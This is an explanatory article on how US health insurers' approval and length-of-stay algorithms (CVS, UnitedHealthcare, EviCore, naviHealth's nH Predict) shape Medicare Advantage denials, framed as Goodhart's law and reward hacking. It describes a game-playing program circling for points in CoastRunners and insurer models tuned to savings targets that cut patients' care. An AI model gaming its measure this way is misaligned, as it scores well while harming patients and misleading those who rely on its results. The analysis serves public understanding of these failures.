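# Claim denials and upcoding by health insurance and billing AI as reward hacking

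## How medical claims are approved and paid, and what reward hacking is

Health insurers in the United States use software to help decide which treatments to pay for and for how long. Hospitals, doctors and insurers also use software to find diagnoses in medical records and to choose the billing codes that set payment. These systems work towards a number, such as money saved, days of care or dollars billed. Government investigators, journalists and people suing the companies have described cases in which the number improved while patients, taxpayers or employers were left worse off. The companies dispute many of these accounts. Machine-learning researchers call a similar failure reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track.

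Many of these cases involve Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the same benefits, often with extras. About 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, chose the private plans in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

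### Two ways of paying

Traditional Medicare pays mostly by fee-for-service, with a separate payment for each service, item or hospital stay. As MedPAC explains in *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), a provider's profit on an additional service is the payment minus the marginal cost, which is the extra expense of delivering that service. Medicare sets its rates near average cost, which includes a share of the cost of buildings and machines. So once a hospital owns a scanner, an additional scan usually earns money even if the patient hardly needs it. Fee-for-service also gives providers less reason to turn away very sick patients, who need many services.

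Medicare Advantage reverses the incentive because the government pays the plan a monthly sum for each member, whether or not the member sees a doctor. MedPAC expects the payments to average $16,242 per member in 2026, or about $1,350 a month. Medicare raises or lowers the sum based on the member's recorded diagnoses and other characteristics, which is called risk adjustment. The plan then pays the doctors and facilities, often by fee-for-service, and keeps whatever it does not spend on care.

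However, some of the money that a plan saves on care reaches its members in later years. Plans submit yearly bids that include their administrative costs and profit, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) describes. A plan that bids below a benchmark for its area gets part of the difference back as a rebate, which it must spend on extra benefits such as dental care or lower premiums. Members can also leave a plan they dislike, and poor quality ratings cost a plan money. Plans still have a strong incentive to spend less, and they respond to it. MedPAC estimates that their medical spending is 15 to 18 percent below what traditional Medicare would have spent.

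MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay $76 billion, or 14 percent, more for Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes the gap mainly to members who need less care than their risk scores predict and to the larger number of diagnoses that plans record.

Employers are a third kind of payer. Many large companies pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to run the plan. A refused claim therefore initially saves the employer money, and an inflated bill costs it money.

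### From the hospital to the nursing home

Suppose a 78-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip in a fall and has surgery the next morning. Under traditional Medicare's rules, the hospital would receive one fixed sum for her stay, regardless of its length. According to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), Medicare starts with base rates of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, adjusts them for local wages and other factors, and multiplies them by a weight for the patient's diagnosis group. Most groups split further according to whether the patient's record lists complications or other illnesses. A more serious recorded complication can therefore raise the payment, while an extra day in the hospital normally raises only the hospital's costs.

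A hospital paid on these terms gains by discharging the patient early. Medicare therefore pays less, for certain diagnoses, when a patient leaves for a nursing facility at least a day sooner than is typical. Private plans negotiate their own terms with hospitals, and outsiders know little about them.

Her doctors think she cannot yet manage at home, so they recommend a skilled nursing facility, where she would have nursing care and daily therapy. From here on, her doctors recommend care and the plan decides whether to pay for it. In 2026, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require approval before a skilled nursing stay, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. The hospital or nursing facility sends the request, and an employee of the plan or of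 a contractor reviews it.

A lot of money depends on the answer. According to KFF, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, about what a plan receives for an average member in a year. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, compares average costs in traditional Medicare for 2022, which were about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits and $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Plans pay their own negotiated rates, so their savings will differ from these figures, but home care is probably still cheaper for them.

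If the plan refuses, she can go home with visiting nurses, pay for the facility herself, or wait in the hospital while someone contests the decision. KFF reports that federal inspectors found an initial refusal delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average. Many members owe a charge for each day in the hospital, so waiting may also cost her money.

Suppose the plan approves. Traditional Medicare pays skilled nursing facilities by the day. MedPAC's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2025) lists the six components of the urban base rate for 2026, which add up to about $524 a day before adjustments. Medicare covers at most 100 days, and from day 21 the patient pays part of each day's cost ($209.50 in 2025). A facility whose daily rate is above its costs makes money on each further day, while a plan that pays by the day spends more. The patient wants to walk safely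 again but can't easily judge whether that will take two weeks or five.

The plan, or its contractor, keeps checking whether she still needs skilled care. When it decides she does not, the facility gives her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which lists the date payment will end.

### Review before, during and after care

Her plan has now used two of the three main kinds of review. Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before care begins. In continued-stay review, the insurer decides during a stay whether to keep paying. The third kind comes after treatment, when an insurer or auditor examines the provider's bill and may refuse payment or demand money back. Traditional Medicare relies mainly on this third kind. A wrong refusal after treatment starts a dispute about money, whereas a wrong refusal beforehand can mean the patient never gets the treatment.

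In 1983 only 14 percent of employee health plans required prior authorization for hospital admissions, according to survey evidence that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected. Later in the decade reviewers mostly negotiated with doctors and refused an estimated 1 to 2 percent of requests. Computers made it practical to review large numbers of cases individually. By 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers were making nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions a year, according to KFF. The three largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, told the Subcommittee that their automated systems are allowed to approve requests but not to refuse them, and that a physician must make any final refusal on medical grounds.

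HHS, the federal health department, lists five levels of appeal for a patient who disagrees. The first appeal goes back to the plan. If the plan upholds its refusal, it must forward the case to an independent review entity, an outside organization under contract to Medicare. That organization has 30 days to decide on care the patient has not yet received, or 72 hours if the case is urgent, according to Medicare Interactive's *Medicare Advantage Appeals*. The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge, which requires at least $200 in dispute in 2026. The fourth is the Medicare Appeals Council, and the fifth is a federal court, where the minimum is $1,960. The *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, shows no statutory deadline for the judge or the council. In 2022, patients appealed fewer than 10 percent of refused requests.

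Patients whose covered stay is about to end can use a faster appeal to an outside body called a quality improvement organization. According to Medicare's guide *Your right to a fast appeal*, a patient who loses owes nothing extra for the days before the date on the notice but may have to pay for any day after it. If the patient wins, the plan can still issue a new notice. Acentra's *Webinar Questions and Answers* states that, since January 2025, the plan must first explain what has changed in the patient's condition.

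Acentra is one of these reviewing organizations. Medicare Advantage members brought 93 percent of the appeals it received over discharge from skilled nursing facilities, and it sided with the patient in 48 percent of those cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). The 93 percent is well above the plans' share of Medicare enrollment. The 48 percent covers only people who chose to appeal, who presumably had better cases than most, so it isn't an error rate for all decisions to end payment.

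### Why insurers review care at all

There is a serious case for review. Under fee-for-service, providers earn more by doing more, so they will sometimes do too much, and patients and taxpayers share the bill. KFF says insurers use review to try to cut unnecessary or low-value care and restrain costs.

Billing also goes wrong on a large scale. MedPAC (2026) cites an official estimate of $56.7 billion in improper Medicare payments for fiscal year 2025, including $28.8 billion in traditional Medicare and $23.7 billion in Medicare Advantage. Total Medicare spending in 2024 was $1.1 trillion. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) defines improper payments as those that do not meet the program's requirements. The total includes underpayments and claims with too little paperwork to show whether the payment was proper, so it does not measure fraud, although people often quote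 it as if it did.

Less care does not always mean worse care. Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) than people in traditional Medicare, yet some studies have found that they do as well or better on measures such as hospital readmissions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a severe critic of the insurers, acknowledges these studies and cites one from 2018 on hip-fracture patients. Such comparisons tend to use data from 2018 or earlier, before the rise in refusals that the Subcommittee documented. They suggest that patients could do without some of the days of care that plans stopped paying for, but it is difficult to tell which days those were.

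### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

An insurer cannot easily measure whether a patient received the right care, but it can count days in a facility, requests refused and dollars paid. A quantity that stands in for the goal is called a proxy. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work tolerably well as long as nobody has much reason to raise or lower the number for its own sake.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a short stay in a nursing facility may mean that the patient recovered quickly. But if managers reward short stays, some patients will go home before they can climb the stairs, and the average stay will look just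 as good as if they had recovered.

Reward hacking is the corresponding failure in machine learning, where a program trained to raise a numerical score does so without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles through them. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players typically did. This required no intent to cheat, because the program was trained to earn points, and points were a poor measure of how well it raced.

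Medicare had this problem long before anyone applied machine learning to claims. MedPAC calls it "gaming" and finds that all of Medicare's main payment methods are vulnerable to it. Fee-for-service providers can sell services of little value. Plans can encourage doctors to document as many diagnoses as possible, and can choose which doctors to contract with so that their results improve "on paper without actually changing cost or quality outcomes" for individual patients.

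In the boat race, the researchers who accepted the game's score as a target were also the people disappointed by the result. In health insurance, the operator, meaning the organization that deploys a system and chooses its target, may be content with a result that harms patients or the taxpayers and employers who pay, and these people seldom have a say in the target. The system can therefore fail in two ways. Its target may be a poor proxy for what the operator wants, or the target may serve the operator well while the operator's aims conflict with the interests of the people affected. Whether the second kind of failure counts as reward hacking depends on how the term is defined, and the two kinds need different remedies.

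The number a system tracks therefore matters. Software that handles requests for care could track the approval rate, but the insurers' systems in the documented cases more often track savings, days of care or denials. Billing systems track payment. In a 2019 presentation that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in the previous year by denying requests for stays in inpatient facilities. CVS also tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it put profits at risk by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny.

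## What insurers' approval models are built to maximize

The model CVS tested was an approval model, a common type of software that estimates how likely an insurer's own reviewers are to approve a request for care. The insurer immediately approves the requests most likely to be approved and sends the rest to nurses and doctors for review. The software usually cannot refuse care itself, but the operator chooses which requests are reviewed, and reviewers refuse some of those.

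### Labels, scores and thresholds

Some of this software only applies written rules. For post-acute care, CVS has used both a rules engine, which approves any request that meets a fixed list of criteria, and a predictive model, which approves requests that resemble those the company approved before, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Rules-based programs are more common in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid.

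Engineers build a predictive model from old requests. Each request comes with facts such as the diagnosis, the patient's age and the service the doctor wanted, and with a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. The label is often what the insurer decided at the time. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes insurers' AI as learning from historical claims outcomes and predicting coverage decisions from past patterns. CVS trained its model on requests from 2017 and the first nine months of 2018, then tested it on requests from the next seven months.

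The model uses the data to give each new request a score, for example a 93 percent chance of approval. The operator chooses a threshold, say 90 percent. Requests that score higher are approved automatically, and a person reviews the others.

The labels are wrong wherever the old decisions were wrong. Suppose an insurer's reviewers refused 40 percent of requests for rehabilitation after a stroke, and half of those refusals broke the coverage rules. Then 80 percent of the requests deserved approval. A model that can't tell the stroke patients apart will score each request at 60 percent, because it predicts what the reviewers did. If the threshold for automatic approval is 75 percent, all these requests go to the reviewers, whereas a model trained on correct labels would have approved them. If the reviewers keep deciding as before, their new refusals become labels for the next model.

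Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that AI can entrench old errors in this way. They add that the training data may not reflect recent changes in coverage policy, so a model may keep applying a rule that the insurer has dropped. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, also warns in Norman and Tahir's video report, *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, that AI could "replicate a bad human system", though Mello's team found real benefits too. A low score leads to a review rather than straight to a refusal, so a careful reviewer can still correct the old error.

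The approval threshold matters as much as the labels. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's model automatically approves 7,000 of 10,000 requests, and reviewers refuse 20 percent of the other 3,000, which makes 600 denials. The insurer then raises the threshold so that 5,000 requests go to review. Because the extra 2,000 are stronger requests, reviewers refuse a smaller share, 18 percent, but that makes 900 denials. Denials have risen by half, although the software still only approves requests. A manager who watched only the reviewers' refusal rate would think the company had become more lenient.

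The 300 additional denials may or may not be wrong. If the patients did not need the treatments, the plan was wasting money under the looser threshold. If the reviewers were rushed or pressured to save money, many of the patients lost care that the plan owed them.

The effect on denials also depends on how requests were reviewed before. If people used to read all 10,000 requests, either threshold probably reduces denials, because thousands of requests no longer risk a refusal. Insurers seem to have this comparison in mind when they describe the software as a way to speed up approvals. But the comparison assumes that the insurer doesn't use the cheaper process to require approval for more care. In January 2019, CVS expected the division that covers its Medicare Advantage members to receive 16 percent more requests for surgeries and other procedures that year, while the clinical team reviewing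 them shrank from 242 people to 220. The net effect is unknown, because MACPAC reports that no study has compared denial rates with and without automation.

### What CVS counted as a mistake

CVS ran its model at two settings, which a November 2019 presentation labeled "Maximize savings" and "Maximize auto-approvals". An automatic approval saves the cost of a reviewer's time, but it also means paying for some care that a reviewer would have refused. CVS called the cost of that care "medical cost loss". The savings setting automatically approved requests only where the saved time was worth more than the expected loss. The approvals setting kept approving requests until the savings and the loss were equal.

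On nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members, the savings setting produced a net gain of about $3.6 million, while the looser approvals setting produced a net loss of more than $400,000. The approvals setting saved roughly $4 million more in reviewers' time but added over $8 million in medical costs. The difference came from what CVS called the "Mistake" rate, which was 1.5 percent at the savings setting and 2.1 percent at the approvals setting.

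A "Mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied. The Subcommittee doesn't describe a similar count of patients whom reviewers had wrongly refused. So if a reviewer in late 2018 wrongly refused a stroke patient whom the model would have approved, CVS's test counted the approval as the model's mistake.

Figures from a later presentation suggest how far apart the two amounts were. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions, across all its lines of business, would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It credited its 225,000 denials of such admissions with $2.5 billion in savings, or about $11,100 each.

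Let *p* be the probability that a reviewer would approve a request, *a* the cost of the review and *c* the cost of the care. Automatic approval saves *a* every time and loses *c* in the share of cases, 1 − *p*, that a reviewer would have refused. It pays only if

*a* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*c*.

If a review costs $76 and the care costs $11,100, skipping the review saves money only when the chance that a reviewer would approve the care is at least 99.3 percent. For a $500 scan, the threshold is about 85 percent. This calculation simplifies whatever CVS actually ran, but it explains why a model that maximizes savings sends expensive care to human review even when a refusal is unlikely. The formula does not include what the patient would lose from a wrong refusal.

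CVS's tests fit this pattern. At the savings setting, the "Mistake" rate was 0.5 percent for acute hospital admissions and 5.2 percent for post-acute care. A presentation the next month suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage admissions, but only 2.0 percent of those for post-acute care.

CVS told the Subcommittee that it used these models to gather and analyze data, and that they made no admission decisions in the years under investigation, 2019 to 2022. It put a version into use in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities, so the model can't explain any refusal before 2023. The company also said that it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically, but its internal papers mentioned that aim less often as it concentrated on savings. The tests are evidence that CVS judged the model by its financial effect.

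### CVS's other plans

Another project, Project Moses, would approve routine procedures automatically so that CVS could concentrate on billing codes with a "significant" probability of denial. This is sensible insofar as reviewers' time is better spent on doubtful requests than on obvious ones. But in practice, the probability of denial was the probability that CVS itself would refuse, so the company was using its past policy to choose what to review next. CVS says the project began only in August 2020 and covered a limited number of procedures.

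CVS welcomed faster approvals as long as they did not reduce its savings from denials. Most of the $660 million in savings that it counted for 2018 came from refused admissions. The agenda for a March 2022 meeting on automation listed a "significant opportunity" to approve more requests automatically. It also recorded that CVS had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

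Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests that CVS put through prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent, while its enrollment grew by about 40 percent. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities hardly moved, from 18.8 to 19.7 percent. But because there were so many more requests, those rates imply that denials rose from about 22,000 to 37,000, an increase that an auditor would mostly have missed by checking only the rate.

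CVS also bought software to shorten or avoid facility stays. The software, called Post-Acute Analytics (PAA) after its vendor, was supposed to monitor patients in real time with AI while "optimizing" the use of skilled nursing facilities. CVS listed medical cost savings as its main value. In April 2021, a vice president told colleagues that the Medicare business needed $19.5 million in savings for 2022 and that ideas were due by the middle of the following week. One suggestion, "Deploy PAA?", had the highest projected savings of the group's ideas.

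CVS first expected the software to save $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021, the forecast for an expanded program was $77.3 million over three years. Much of that growth presumably reflects the expansion, since the program began in Ohio and Kentucky and CVS had approved it in 16 states by late 2022. The Subcommittee does not report what CVS actually saved. CVS also planned a medical review team that it would evaluate partly on how much the team reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. CVS ended the program in 2023.

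The documents leave little doubt that CVS set savings targets for tools that affected care, and that it dropped or constrained plans that would have reduced denials. They provide much less evidence about any particular patient. A request that CVS refused may have failed Medicare's criteria, and a company that wants savings can still apply those criteria correctly. CVS says that reviewers could see the software's recommendations, but that it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base their decisions on them. An investigator would need the individual files to find out whether the recommendations influenced any reviewers, ideally with some reviewers who saw them and some who did not.

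### UnitedHealthcare's authorization model

UnitedHealthcare's own tests came closer to measuring how a model affected decisions. In March 2021 a company committee heard about an "Auto Authorization Model" that approved some requested procedures automatically and "force pended" others, meaning that it held them for the review team. The factors it weighed included the service's current denial rate, its potential for fraud, waste and abuse, and the money the company could save by not using a human reviewer. Because the denial rate was an input, a service that UnitedHealthcare had often refused was presumably more likely to go to review.

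Early tests produced "faster handle times" and a higher denial rate, according to minutes from April 2021. The minutes attributed the extra denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning evidence against the treatment. In May, committee members worried about the cost of rising manual review rates in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some requests from automatic decision to review.

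The Subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials, but they refused more often when they used the model. UnitedHealthcare's explanation may be right, because a hurried reviewer can easily miss a line in a long medical record. But checking only for missed reasons to refuse won't reveal missed reasons to approve, and the Subcommittee quotes nothing to suggest that the testers looked for both. The higher denial rate alone doesn't show whether reviews became more careful or just harsher.

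At its April meeting, the same committee approved a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to the relevant parts of a patient's record. The company said the tool was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case, and in tests it cut six to ten minutes from each review. When members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. Mello and colleagues worry that when software selects the evidence, it may give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer.

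UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022. The company was also handing that work to its sister company naviHealth in that period, so the timing does not show that the authorization model caused the increase.

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

Many insurers leave these decisions to a contractor. The largest is EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns and which reviews requests for specialized care such as scans, heart procedures and cancer treatment. CVS sends EviCore more than 60 percent of its prior authorization requests. In 2024 ProPublica and the news outlet The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore could raise or lower the threshold of its approval algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial".

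Five former employees described how EviCore uses an algorithm to adjust its denials. The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. EviCore can review every request that scores below 95 percent to produce more denials, or only those below 75 percent to produce fewer. "We could control that," a former executive told ProPublica. If the scores are accurate, reviewers will refuse between 5 and 25 percent of the requests that score between 75 and 95 percent.

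EviCore's contracts could make that control valuable. Some insurers pay it a flat rate for reviews. Under a risk contract, EviCore takes on the cost of the care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the bill below that, it keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. The company also advertised a return of three dollars for every dollar an insurer spent on its services.

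Former employees said that EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling its clients if savings looked too small to justify a contract. They also said it loosened the settings when doctors or employers complained about refusals. One former employee said that Aetna (CVS's insurance business) and Cigna were among the companies that had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Cigna did not respond to a question about this. Aetna did not answer directly but said it never automates denials on medical grounds.

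In its statement on EviCore's behalf, Cigna said the company used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It said the savings came naturally from better care and less waste. EviCore said it bases decisions solely on its medical guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client, and Cigna said the staff who develop algorithms work separately from the reviewers. These claims could all be true even as the threshold changes, because the threshold determines who gets a review and the guidelines apply only during a review. The company defended itself more bluntly, saying "We aren't in the denial business, we're in the approval business," in an interview published by Evernorth, the Cigna business that includes EviCore.

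Aetna's *Illinois 2022 eviCore Prior Authorization Statistics* reports that EviCore denied 18 percent of 5,739 requests. The rate was 22 percent of 6,664 requests in the 2023 edition and 20 percent of 7,465 in the 2024 edition. Changes in the threshold, the mix of requests or the guidelines could explain these differences. Nearly all the denials cited medical necessity. EviCore told ProPublica that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless Aetna counts poorly documented requests as medically unnecessary.

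Denial counts also leave out requests that doctors stop making. In 2019 EviCore reported to Vermont's Medicaid program that requests for cardiology scans had fallen by 38 percent in a little over a year. Cigna says that doctors order fewer inappropriate tests once they know the latest evidence. Doctors told ProPublica that some colleagues give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company is so hard. Both probably happen, and the size of the drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

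One case in ProPublica's report shows how hard it is to link a patient's outcome to a company's settings. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for a 61-year-old Ohio welder who was short of breath, and later approved a cheaper stress test. He died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the catheterization was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the stress test. The report doesn't include the score his request received or show whether a different threshold would have led to approval. EviCore and his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, declined to discuss the case.

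### How insurers test their models

More recent evidence is mostly self-reported by insurers and vendors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. Among companies that sell individual policies, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests and 12 percent to deny them, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The second figure seems inconsistent with the industry's usual assurance that AI only approves requests. Some of those companies may mean administrative denials, such as rejecting an incomplete form. One state told MACPAC that its system issues such denials automatically.

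Insurers in the NAIC survey reported tests that included checks for bias and for "drift", a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Many measure accuracy with standard tools such as the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model's prediction matches the recorded answer. These tools work well when the recorded answer is reliable, as when a later biopsy confirms or rules out a cancer. If the recorded answer is the insurer's own earlier decision, a perfect score shows only that the model reproduces those decisions.

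Vendors' descriptions of their methods don't show whether they avoid this problem. Cohere Health's *Real time approval 85% of prior authorization decisions with AI-powered intelligence* advertises a system that tests its results against historical data and refines its rules. Evernorth's *How touchless prior authorization process reduces provider burden and accelerates patient care* describes real-time approval for requests that are likely to meet evidence-based guidelines. Meeting those guidelines is a better target than past approvals if Evernorth measures it independently of those approvals. Brian Covino, Cohere's chief medical officer, told Medical Economics that the company's clinicians train its AI. That could correct bad labels if the clinicians judge each case against the coverage rules instead of copying the earlier decision.

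Outsiders have little means of checking these models. Mello and colleagues report that a significant share of insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, and that one large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, too many for meaningful oversight. No one MACPAC interviewed reported developing measures specifically for automated prior authorization. Several said a state might notice a plan's automation only if its approval or denial figures changed visibly. One patient advocate found a coding error in a state's own algorithm, but only after it had led to many people being denied care.

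## nH Predict: forecasting nursing-home stays and ending payment for them

The nH Predict algorithm forecasts how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility, unlike an approval model, which predicts what an insurer's own reviewers will decide. Its owner, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers and belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of UnitedHealthcare. In 2023 naviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers. The plans it served covered more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

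Much of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT. Their 2023 articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth disputes the reporters' main conclusion and has given its own account in a lawsuit that patients and their families brought in November 2023.

Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, paid $6 million for the small company that owned the algorithm, then built naviHealth around it. He proposed to insurers that naviHealth would manage their members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and everyone would share the savings. Scully sold naviHealth for $410 million in 2015. In 2020 Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, bought it at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

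### From the patient's file to the notice

A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, starts by entering the patient's details. STAT described a coordinator working on the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The coordinator typed in his diagnoses, then chose answers from menus about how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet.

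The program searches a database of about 6 million past patients for similar people, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Within minutes, it estimated that this man would stay 17 days. Its six-page report also covers the therapy he is likely to need and the help he will need after he leaves. Former employees said naviHealth ran the tool while patients were in the hospital and again when they reached the nursing facility.

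The forecast can only be as good as the stays in the database, and naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where they came from. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, a home she can get around in and enough money to stay. If a past patient left because she could no longer pay, the program counts her departure the same way as a recovery. NaviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so some stays may have ended because an insurer stopped paying. The forecast could also be too long, since nursing homes that earn money by the day may have kept some patients longer than necessary.

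According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 coordinators handle continued-stay reviews and use nH Predict "to assist in setting dates for medical necessity review". The company adds that coordinators are responsible for the schedule and rely on their clinical judgment. On the review date, the coordinator, who may not deny care, collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician.

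NaviHealth has about 122 of these physicians, whom it calls medical directors and trains for eight to twelve weeks. UnitedHealth Group says only the medical directors can deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. If the physician decides the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives the notice giving the date payment will end. A training document that STAT obtained told coordinators to discuss the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that patients would not be "surprised" by a denial, and to discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial.

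So even on the company's account, the forecast affects when a patient's coverage comes up for a decision. A short forecast brings the first review forward, which leaves more time for further ones. If some reviews are wrong, more reviews mean a higher risk of losing coverage wrongly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending payment for someone who still needs care, and that the errors are independent. Over four weeks, the risk of wrongly losing coverage would be 10 percent for a patient with one review and 34 percent for a patient with four.

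### The 3 percent and 1 percent targets

A coordinator can use a forecast to plan, for example by ordering a walker and arranging for a visiting nurse when a patient is expected to go home in about 17 days. Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what patients would need. They objected that after Optum bought the company in 2020, managers began to treat the predicted date as a deadline for staff.

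Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 tightened it to less than 1 percent. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

Former coordinators said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the additional days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up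 and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the case is better evidence of pressure on staff than of a wrongful denial.

UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or encourage employees to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson acknowledged the 1 percent target but said that it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look into the reasons if coordinators missed the target, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

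STAT and UnitedHealth both say that physicians make the final decision, and UnitedHealth does not deny that the target existed. They disagree about how much the target influenced decisions. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it, a rule that is supposed to protect patients. The rule offers much less protection if a coordinator may lose her job for approving too many days. She also decides which cases go to a physician and prepares the file that the physician reads.

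Some of the strongest evidence that physicians deferred to the forecast concerns patients on intravenous antibiotics. Medicare classes intravenous treatment as skilled care, so coverage in these cases depends less on judging how well a patient walks. In 2021, naviHealth employees in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients needed more days of intravenous antibiotics when the algorithm indicated they could go home. A supervisor told the employees that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

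LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, described a similar case to the Senate. The algorithm had forecast a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer, and the plan did not cover the extra days. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the employees' complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, cautioned that whether such denials broke Medicare's rules depends on the details.

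The target also makes it harder to judge how accurate the forecast is. The usual check is to compare it with how long patients actually stayed. But if staff work to end stays on the predicted day, the two numbers will match even when the forecast is wrong, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A difference of less than 1 percent would look very accurate but could just mean that payment stopped on schedule.

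### Why an accurate forecast can leave patients short

A forecast can be accurate and still be a bad rule for ending payment. In a hypothetical example, ten patients have similar injuries, and nH Predict forecasts 17 days for each of them. They actually need 9, 11, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 44 days. The forecast is the median, so five patients need less time and five need more.

If the insurer stops paying for everyone at day 17, the five quicker patients lose nothing because they have already gone home. The other five lose 1, 3, 7, 13 and 27 days of paid care, a total of 51 of the 200 days the group needed. The patient who recovers most slowly accounts for more than half of the lost days.

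NaviHealth's target was less strict than a fixed cutoff because it applied to the whole group. The forecasts add up to 170 days, so a 1 percent allowance permits 171 whole days. The quicker patients use 64 days and the slower ones use 85 by day 17, which leaves 22 days for extensions. The slower patients need 51 more days, so a coordinator who wants to meet the target must still leave 29 days of needed care unpaid and choose which patients lose that coverage.

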